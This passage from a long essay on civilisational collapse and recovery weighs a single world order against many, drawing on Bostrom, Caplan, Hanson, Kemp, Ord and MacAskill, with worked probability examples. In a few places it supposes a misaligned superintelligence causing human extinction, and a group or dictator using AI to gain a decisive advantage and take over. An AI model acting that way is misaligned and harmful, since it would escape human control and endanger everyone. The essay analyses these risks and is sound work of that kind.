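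Recovery would take an estimated 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic average. If recovery takes T years on average and the yearly risk of natural extinction is r, the chance of recovering before extinction is about 1/(1 + rT). The long survival of the human genus suggests that r is below 1 in 870,000. At that limit, an average recovery time of 30,000 years gives a 97 percent chance of recovery, and 100 years gives 99.99 percent. These are the two ends of Rodriguez's range.

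Most of the speed comes from the fourth row, which she calls very speculative. If institutions and values gave no help, the combined effect would be about 0.5 to 9 times, and recovery might take nearly twice as long as the first industrialisation. The formula would still give at least an 84 percent chance of recovery. Whether today's values survive therefore has little effect on the odds of recovery, but it does affect how long recovery takes and what kind of civilisation comes back.

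The formula also assumes that only natural extinction can stop a recovery. When Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She also said she now thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

William MacAskill is also optimistic about recovery. In a video summarising the chapter on collapse in his book *What We Owe the Future*, A Happier World points out that losing 99 percent of people would leave 80 million, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. But the survivors would have machines, buildings and libraries, and probably some engineers and chemists. MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at roughly 95 percent if coal is easy to reach and 90 percent if it isn't. All these figures are judgments, since no known disaster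 has killed more than a fifth of humanity.

### Depleted fuel and lost skills

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the world's easily mined coal. Rodriguez thinks enough remains for at least one more attempt at industrialising. In 2018 a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. Charcoal could replace some of the missing coal, though only where survivors had plenty of forest. A Happier World's summary treats the loss of accessible coal as more serious, and as a further reason to stop burning it now.

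Skills may be harder to replace than fuel. When a craft has only a few teachers, most pupils end up a little worse than their teacher, and there are too few pupils for one to do better by chance. Torres islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seagoing canoes this way. Europeans mostly forgot how to make concrete and did not relearn it until 1824, although they could still examine the Pantheon's concrete dome in Rome.

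The world has 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 of them in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books might last for centuries. Survivors could learn crop rotation and hygiene from these books. They would find it much harder to learn surgery or precision engineering, which rely on practical skills that nobody has written down.

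Rebuilding after a collapse could become harder as AI improves. If machines do most skilled work for a generation before the collapse, fewer survivors will have practised any of it, and much of the world's knowledge may be stored in systems that need a working chip industry to run.

### Who would govern a recovered world

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, also thinks extinction and permanent collapse are unlikely but that they can't be ruled out. In a comment on A Happier World's video, he argued that a more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate afterwards, since they might be much worse than today's.

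Rodriguez gives some reason to expect institutions and norms to survive a collapse. They often outlast tools, and many modern ones have roots in ancient Rome or old religions. But the survivors would not be representative of humanity. A nuclear war fought mainly in the north would leave more people alive in the southern hemisphere, and years of hunger might favour groups that were well armed and obedient. Their descendants could build superintelligence with values that few people hold now.

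People who rebuilt civilisation would probably face the same choice between one authority and several. They would know from old books that thinking machines were possible. They might refuse to build any, especially if AI had caused the disaster, but Rodriguez doubts that such a refusal would last. Every group would have to keep to it for generations, while the first to break it would gain an advantage. She remarks that enforcing the rule worldwide would probably take advanced technology.

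A collapse could also change the number of competitors. Britain's industrial inventions spread fairly quickly because trade already connected much of the world. If recovering societies had little contact, the first to industrialise might be centuries ahead of the rest and could conquer them long before anyone rebuilt a computer. A collapse could therefore make a world government more likely, even though it would first break up existing governments.

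### War over who gets there first

A great power could avoid a race by developing more slowly, but doing so alone would be risky. Butterick's *The collapse of complex societies* describes Tainter's general version of this problem, in which a country that slowed its economy to prevent a later collapse would make itself vulnerable to domination by another.

If fear of falling behind led to war, one side might win outright. It would need to disarm its enemy before the enemy could retaliate, and to keep enough data centres and factories to finish building superintelligence. A war that began before the leader had weapons capable of disarming its enemy would be much less likely to produce a victor that still had a society to govern.

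Countries that stayed out of the war might benefit most. If two rivals each had 35 percent of the world's industry, and war destroyed four-fifths of theirs but nobody else's, the bystanders' share would rise from 30 to 68 percent. The First World War had a milder effect, breaking up or overthrowing four empires while the United States grew stronger. Real bystanders would suffer too, from lost trade and perhaps failed harvests. They might also be unable to build superintelligence for years, because so few places make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. The likely result would be several weakened powers and a later race to build superintelligence, possibly between different countries.

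The war could also leave no functioning great power. Bostrom thinks even an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia would probably not cause extinction, so a recovery like the one Rodriguez describes might follow. But survivors of this war could inherit trained AI models. Anyone who found a copy and could power an undamaged data centre might have advanced AI before they had a reliable food supply. With no rival or court to restrain it, one small group could end up in charge. Its advantage would last only until the chips wore out, unless the AI helped it make more in time.

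### Would a single system fail everywhere at once?

An AI-run order might be much harder to destroy than today's civilisation, because machines cannot catch diseases and would not need crops, which die when dust blocks out the sun. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did most of its global damage through the atmosphere.

A digital pandemic is unlikely to arise by accident. Biological viruses evolve because copying sometimes introduces errors, but error correction can remove nearly all such errors from software. Harmful programs would come mostly from people or machines that wrote them on purpose.

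This reasoning is about whether the order would survive, and the people living under it might not. The reasoning holds partly because an AI civilisation would not need people for anything. After an eruption, the machines enforcing a constitution could keep running while everyone it was meant to protect starved. If the AIs running the order cared about people, they could store food for them, but they would have to do so deliberately.

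The risk of hacking leaves a serious gap in the case that such an order would be resilient. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call cybersecurity their main uncertainty about threats to a dominant institution's power. The geological record gives some idea of how often large asteroids hit Earth, but there is no comparable record of clever opponents attacking a world government run by AI.

Centralisation could remove the protection of having independent groups, like Rodriguez's scattered survivors, which rarely all fail together. Regions that share one piece of software might. The number of independent systems matters more for this risk than the number of governments, because a world government could require each region to run different software, and a hundred sovereign states could all rent the same model.

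A region that can feed, power and defend itself when the centre fails can also do so if it secedes. A ruler who fears secession therefore has a reason to keep every region dependent on the centre, even if this makes the whole order easier to destroy.

Tainter's theory suggests a slower way for a single order to fail. As Bostrom summarises it, societies solve problems such as food shortages by adding bureaucracy, infrastructure, armies and colonies. The first additions usually bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less benefit for the resources they use. A society that cannot scale back eventually uses so many resources to maintain itself that it collapses.

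Suppose each new layer of officials uses 10 units of grain a year. The first layer might organise irrigation that yields 50 more units, the second might add 15, and the third only 5. The third layer uses more grain than it adds, but its officials may be powerful enough to keep their jobs. AI could greatly reduce the resources needed for administration, so that later layers still added more than they used. A world government could also cut back without the risk of conquest that separate states face. But it would have no competitor whose success exposed its waste.

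### When collapse set people free

Kemp uses the term *Goliath* for a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He argues that when a Goliath breaks up, its former subjects sometimes live better.

His modern example is Somalia, where rebels overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre in 1991 and central government disappeared. According to Kemp, a decade later deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30 percent, infant mortality by 24 percent and extreme poverty by almost 20 percent. People could speak and travel more freely. Most measures of development improved relative to neighbouring countries, although school enrolment and adult literacy fell.

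Ancient Egypt is a similar case. After the Old Kingdom broke up around 2200 BC, a provincial governor claimed in his tomb inscription that starving people were eating their own children. But archaeologists have found little evidence of mass death, and the tombs of ordinary people became richer. In one poem about the period, the narrator complains that servants speak freely and that grain has become common property. Kemp argues that most surviving accounts of collapse come from the people who lost the most from it.

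Civil war and famine killed a very large number of people in Somalia in the early 1990s, but a comparison across ten years can hide these deaths because they do not appear in the later averages. Somalia could also still import medicines, food and telephones because the rest of the world had not collapsed.

A global collapse would have no such outside world. Kemp himself expects future collapses to be far grimmer than past ones. About 90 percent of people in the Roman Empire were rural farmers, who could often keep farming when the government fell. More than half of humanity now lives in cities, and three grasses (wheat, rice and maize) supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. Most city-dwellers today could not walk away and live off the land, as people could when Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi where rulers practised human sacrifice, began to fail.

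### Could collapse end a bad permanent order?

Someone facing a tyranny that might last a million years could reasonably hope for its collapse, because the harm to all future generations might outweigh even an enormous disaster. But the disaster would have to hurt the rulers' machines more than the people, and eruptions and pandemics would do the opposite. An AI-run order built to survive them might keep working after everything else had failed.

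A hack or a shared software fault would be more promising, since it could disable the machines without directly harming anyone. But people who relied on those machines for food, water and medicine might then die in huge numbers. If 90 percent of today's population died, that would be more than 7 billion deaths.

The survivors might also end up under another tyranny. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a disaster breaks the old order, a 90 percent chance that the survivors then recover, and a 50 percent chance that the next lasting order is better. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 23 percent. These numbers are invented, but anyone counting on collapse should worry about whether the next order would be better, because the knowledge that made the first tyranny possible would probably survive in books or machines.

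Building a way out of a political order in advance, such as AI systems that stop obeying a government when its term ends, would do far less harm than a collapse. Collapse looks attractive mainly when nobody has done this, and by then the order may be too well defended for anyone to bring it down.

### Why cycles of collapse are unlikely to last

If civilisation kept collapsing and recovering forever, no political order would become permanent. Bostrom thinks such a cycle is unlikely because its cause would have to be very finely balanced. It would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that saw it coming and tried to prevent it, yet never kill everyone. He expects that humanity will eventually die out, build a civilisation that lasts, or change into something no longer human.

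Suppose each round of the cycle carries a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of producing a lasting civilisation. The chance that the cycle is still going after n rounds is 0.85^n, which is about 20 percent after ten rounds and 0.03 percent after 50. In this example, the cycle is twice as likely to end in a lasting civilisation as in extinction.

Like the argument that society is bound to reach a stable state eventually, this one assumes that the yearly or per-cycle chances do not shrink towards zero. If both chances halved with every round, the cycle would have about a 73 percent chance of never ending. One reason they might shrink is that each civilisation uses up materials that the next one needs. *fruit picking as an existential risk* compares this to picking the lowest apples on a tree first. Rodriguez likewise expects enough resources for one or a few recoveries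 but is much less sure about many.

Depletion would probably not produce endless cycles of collapse and rebuilding. A civilisation that ran out of usable fuel and ore might never again become advanced enough to collapse in the same way, and its people could remain farmers until a natural disaster killed them. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would leave survivors but make rebuilding permanently impossible. Repeated depletion is one candidate, but survivors could recycle metal from ruined cities and get energy from wood, wind and water instead of coal.

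Any civilisation that recovered far enough to build superintelligence could end the cycle of collapse and recovery. An aligned system might prevent the next collapse, while a misaligned one might cause human extinction. A tyranny could also end the cycle, since Bostrom's argument requires only that a civilisation last, whether or not it is worth living in.

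## Is one order safer than many?

People are more likely to build a world authority if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it would make them safer. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks another catastrophe could speed up the formation of a singleton. He also thinks informed resistance might make a singleton less likely if the singleton's costs and risks outweighed its benefits.

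### What one authority could prevent

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. One is the arms race, which wastes resources even if it never leads to war. If two rivals each raise military spending from 2 to 10 percent of output and stay evenly matched, each gives up 8 percent of its output for no gain in security. A singleton could also prevent a race for space like the one Hanson modelled, and it could change the rules of competition if they rewarded traits that nobody wanted.

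Bostrom also hopes that a singleton would protect against extreme inequality, even though it would hold all the power. If nobody founds a common authority beforehand, the first state or group to get superintelligence might take most of the world's resources and become the singleton itself. An authority that people set up before anyone had such an advantage could share the benefits more equally. His argument therefore favors only a singleton founded that early.

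A reader of *Singleton*, a forum post on the risks and benefits of a single world government, doubted that such a government would bring peace. Countries already suffer from terrorism, ethnic violence and wars of secession, and a world government would rule a more varied population than any of them. Civil wars might replace wars between states, but a government with machines that obeyed it could probably suppress them.

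### What would be missing if it went bad

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued for a federation of free states. He thought even separate states at risk of war were better than one monarchy that had absorbed them all. He wrote that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally fall into anarchy.

Kant feared that a world government would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. AI might make the second half of this fear out of date. Laws used to weaken with distance because rulers had too few reliable officials, but machines could enforce the same law everywhere, so the despotism might never collapse.

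Separate states can turn bad too, but Bostrom points out that other states act as a check on them. Rivals may overtake a stagnant state or invade it. Its people can emigrate, foreign inventions eventually reach it, and reformers can point to countries that work better. A bad singleton would face none of these checks.

A singleton could spend much more time under tyranny than a government with free neighbours, even if it were no more likely to become a tyranny. Suppose a free government has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a yearly chance b of ending. In the long run, the share of time spent under tyranny is 0.01/(0.01 + b). If free neighbours raise b to 2 percent, the share is a third. If there are no neighbours and b is 0.1 percent, it is 91 percent.

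Some of these checks would weaken after superintelligence anyway. A ruler whose machines do all the work would lose little if people left, and invading a state with advanced weapons could be worse than tolerating it. The example of a happier country next door would still matter, as long as people could see it.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies within itself so that they could learn from one another. This would help while the singleton stayed good, but if it went bad, it could shut down the societies that made it look bad.

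### Caplan's totalitarian threat

Caplan develops the point about neighbours in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). A totalitarian government tries to control nearly every part of life, whereas an ordinary dictatorship mainly wants to stay in power. Caplan argues that Soviet and Maoist totalitarianism ended because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth for it, not because it was unworkable. Stalin and Mao were very secure while they were starving millions of people to death, and reform came later, when conditions were better.

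He thinks a totalitarian regime faces a dilemma. Contact with richer countries can make its future leaders lose faith in it, as happened in the Soviet Union. If it cuts itself off, it stops learning from abroad and falls behind, until foreigners can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma because it would have no outside world to envy or keep up with. It could even stagnate on purpose, since a ban on all change is easier to apply than a ban on dangerous change.

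A few totalitarian states could be nearly as stable as a single one, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, where three of them divide the world and life is miserable in all of them. In Caplan's account, people's protection therefore depends on at least one free country surviving. Having many countries helps by raising the chance that one of them will liberalise and make the rest look bad by comparison.

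Caplan expects better surveillance to add little to a totalitarian regime's control, because the Soviet Union kept people afraid after Stalin by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the main danger to such a regime is a secret doubter who rises to the top. Brain scans or genetic screening might keep doubters out of the party.

He estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more:

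| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same technology under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Much of the 250-fold difference between the last two figures follows from the definitions, so it doesn't show that unification would make lasting tyranny 250 times as likely. A totalitarian *world* government can hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are today. A tyrant who conquered the world would also reduce the number of countries to one, so the 25 percent figure covers conquest as well as peaceful mergers that later become totalitarian.

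His estimates also fit badly with his expectation that world government will probably emerge over a few centuries. If the chance of ending up with one country were more than 20 percent, that possibility alone would raise his overall estimate above 5 percent. He might reply that a world government could leave its members nominally independent, as the European Union does.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan disagreed because he expects any world government to begin democratically and worries about what it would later become. He doubts that a country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to conquer the others. If he is wrong about that, a world of separate countries is much more dangerous than he estimates, because whichever country gets ahead in AI could conquer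 the rest.

### Unity as a cure for other dangers

Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of other disasters could lead people to accept a world government, which may be the greater threat. He thinks history shows that people underrate doing nothing. Many countries that left poverty alone in the twentieth century grew rich, while many that waged "total war" on it stifled their growth and starved.

Poverty is an encouraging example because a country can recover from a bad decade, but it is a poor guide to a weapon that could kill nearly everyone on its first use, the kind of danger the vulnerable world hypothesis is about. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action.

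If unification raised the probability of lasting tyranny from 0.1 to 25 percent, as in his estimates, and such tyranny were exactly as bad as extinction, unification would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. A peaceful union with strong protections would have to lower it by much less.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* agrees that totalitarians could capture institutions built to control dangerous technology, but does not consider such outcomes particularly likely, because a regime trying to make itself permanent would face technical obstacles and resistance at home and abroad. The discussion under *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another forum post, includes the suggestion that mass surveillance by any familiar kind of government might fail to stop an engineered pandemic, while very good vaccines or protective equipment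 could stop one without surveillance.

Caplan wrote in a post for Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own scenario, and that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that concerned him.

### Decay without competitors

A world government could also fail without becoming cruel. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries that it might rot, commit "civilizational suicide" or forbid people to settle space. Separate states are under pressure to treat people well enough to keep them and their money. They can also copy policies that work elsewhere. If ten countries each try a different policy, each with an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent.

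A world government could run the same ten trials in ten provinces, but its officials would decide which trials to allow and when to end them. If they ignored the results, there would be no rival government to overtake theirs. The central government might therefore keep getting worse for a very long time.

Hanson used to think this danger was remote. Governments seem to become less competent and less accountable as they grow, and most people would regard a world government as illegitimate, so an early attempt would probably not last. He changed his mind while thinking about *futarchy*, his proposal for a government in which people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. If futarchy worked, it could make governing the world practical.

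The outcome would then depend on the goal. A world futarchy with a long-term goal that required civilisation to survive might prevent collapse. One whose goal was to preserve itself while pleasing its residents might be very good at stopping rivals but let a comfortable population shrink until nobody was left. Superintelligent administrators could create the same problem, because they too would remove the incompetence that might otherwise bring down a bad world government.

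In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson proposes judging governance by preference, effectiveness and adaptiveness. The comfortable world that shrinks to nothing would do well on the first two. Its people might find it hard to notice its failure to adapt, because they would be content and have no growing society to compare it with.

### A worked comparison

Suppose any political order has a 10 percent chance of going permanently bad. If the whole world lives under one order, the chance of losing everything is 10 percent. If there are ten independent orders and their failures stay local, everything is lost only when all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But if a single failure would destroy all ten, the chance of losing everything is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

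Most dangers lie between these extremes. Let s be the chance that a local failure spreads and ruins everyone. Ignoring the tiny chance that all ten fail separately, the risk of total loss is 1 − (1 − 0.1s)^10:

| Chance that a failure spreads (s) | Risk of total loss with ten orders | Risk with one order |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 10.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
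| 100% | 65% | 10% |

Ten orders are safer than one in this example only if fewer than about one failure in ten spreads.

The damage from a ruinous economic plan usually stays within one country, as does the slow decay that worries Hanson. An engineered pandemic could spread from one careless or malicious country to the rest. A misaligned superintelligence might also endanger every country, unless other powers had aligned systems strong enough to contain it. Most dictators have ruled only one country, but a dictator with a decisive strategic advantage could take over the others.

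The one-in-ten-billion figure also depends on the orders failing independently. If they all relied on the same AI model, and it had a 2 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the risk of total loss would be at least 2 percent.

Competition might change each order's 10 percent chance of failure. Competing powers may take less care over alignment. If this doubled the chance to 20 percent, and 5 percent of failures spread, the risk of total loss would be 9.6 percent, almost as high as for a single order. But competition could also make each government less likely to turn bad, because it would be under pressure to keep people and money from leaving.

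Dividing the world into several orders does not by itself reduce the number of people who can expect to live under a bad one. Suppose a single world order would have a 10 percent chance of failing, and so would each of ten equally large orders, independently of the others. Each person then has a 10 percent chance of living under a failed order in either case, but with ten orders there is a 65 percent chance that at least one fails. Ten orders are better mainly if losing the whole world would be far more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it, perhaps because the remaining free societies could later help the others recover.

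### The danger of getting there

Even if one order would be safer once it existed, creating it might be dangerous. Bostrom warns that trying to impose a singleton by force would be risky while other powers could fight back. He adds that trying to prevent one from forming could also do harm.

The forum post *Singleton* would accept a world government that was at least as good as any developed democracy today. It asks whether pushing for one would reduce other existential risks by more than it increased the risk of lasting tyranny. Based on an informal reading of history, it suggests that dictatorships are not very stable. Governments seem most likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change, and seem unlikely to get severely worse after the first few generations of leaders. If this is right, forming a world government slowly and by agreement would be much safer than forming one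 by conquest.

Almost all of that evidence comes from states with neighbours, and Caplan thinks the neighbours made the difference. *Singleton* gives Tokugawa Japan, which largely closed itself to foreigners for more than two centuries, as an example of an isolated society. But Japan was not a democracy then, and no large, modern democracy has ever existed without an outside world.

If several powers have superintelligence during the transition, each could misuse it or lose control of it, just as a single power could, and rivals can also start wars through bluffs or accidents. But a bid for sole control encourages secrecy and haste, and could provoke a preventive war.

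It is easy to confuse which route is safer with which one leads to more of the good futures. The answers can differ because leaders may choose the riskier route more often. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bid for sole control ends well 40 percent of the time and an attempt to share power ends well 80 percent of the time, but leaders choose the bid in 70 percent of cases. Then 28 percent of all futures are good ones with a single power, and 24 percent are good ones with several. A forecaster should expect slightly more good futures under one power, even though an adviser should recommend sharing it.

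In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn try to give advice without first settling which order is best. They look for considerations that deserve more weight in planning for superintelligence than in ordinary politics. They call the result a "vector field", because it shows people with different political views which way to move from where they stand. One of their criteria is *conditional stabilisation*, meaning that the world should be able to impose strong central control if avoiding disaster requires it. A libertarian and a socialist could both give this more weight and still disagree about nearly everything else. But someone could seize the means of imposing control and use them when there was no emergency.

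### The long reflection

If nobody knows which order is best, people could try to postpone the choice. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a *long reflection*. Humanity would first make its own destruction very unlikely, then put off irreversible steps such as settling space while it worked out what kind of future was worth having. According to *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill liked the idea because people who disagree about the purpose of civilisation might still agree to aim for it.

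Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, cites suggestions that the long reflection might last centuries, tens of thousands of years or even a million years. He objects that people's ordinary choices about work, family and technology influence one another and can transform a society within a few decades in ways that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks this control would amount to a "world government", even though the pause was supposed to leave open whether to have one.

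He also worries that the pause might never end. People who grew up in a static world might come to think of it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could then block every proposal.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker finds a similar problem at the start of the reflection. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a global government or a single power with all the nuclear weapons, but whether to create either is the sort of question the reflection was meant to consider. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* raises the possibility that separating a stage of reducing risk from a stage of reflection makes no sense. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* objects that halting material progress could damage people's ability to reason and make moral progress, which the reflection depends on.

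Defenders can reply that the pause need only forbid changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and could allow those that are just hard to reverse. This would need much less policing, but it is difficult to say which changes to forbid. If a change counts as reversible however hard it would be to undo, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible. Settling distant stars is more plausibly irreversible than most changes, because nobody could catch ships that had left at nearly the speed of light.

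States have also paused single technologies without a common ruler. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, but in 1963 all three signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. This shows that a narrow pause is possible, at least when few countries can break it and others can detect a violation, but it is weak evidence that the world could pause social change for centuries.

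Another reply is that even a dreary, endless pause would be better than extinction or a future in which competition had eliminated everything people value. That may be true, but it justifies a pause only if those are the alternatives. Superintelligence might also arrive long before humanity was safe enough to begin the long reflection, which then could not help people decide how to govern that arrival.

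### Viatopia and institutions that expire

MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a broader goal. Viatopia is his word for a state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares aiming for it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where they need to go. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia.

MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design a perfect society and aim for it, but past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them little guidance when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once. For example, they would struggle to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

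His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade. He also wants people to keep many futures open, reflect on their values, and argue in ways that let better ideas win over time. The list does not mention a world government. A federation or several powers with reliable treaties might meet its requirements.

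But MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Hanson's objection then applies again, because whoever protects the arrangements has power over everyone who might want to change them. Viatopia is easier to defend than the long reflection mainly because it would not require the world to stop changing.

One way to limit that power is to make it expire, as Forethought proposes for its interim coalition. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends the same for new global governance arrangements, along with delaying decisions about space and trying to slow the intelligence explosion. A forum version, *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, suggests clauses that end a new institution unless its members reauthorise it.

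Requiring an institution to be renewed regularly changes who can block a decision. Suppose major decisions need a two-thirds majority. Just over a third of the members could then prevent the abolition of a permanent institution that had gone bad, but if the institution needed regular renewal, the same share could end it by voting against renewal. The members would still need some way to make the institution obey that vote.

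Expiry also makes a long pause fragile. If members had to renew it every ten years, and each vote had a 99 percent chance of passing, the pause would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 90 percent chance, each vote would need about a 99.9 percent chance of passing, and a vote that nearly always passes is a weak check on the authority that enforces the pause. At 99 percent per vote, a 50-year pause would need only five votes and would have a 95 percent chance of lasting.
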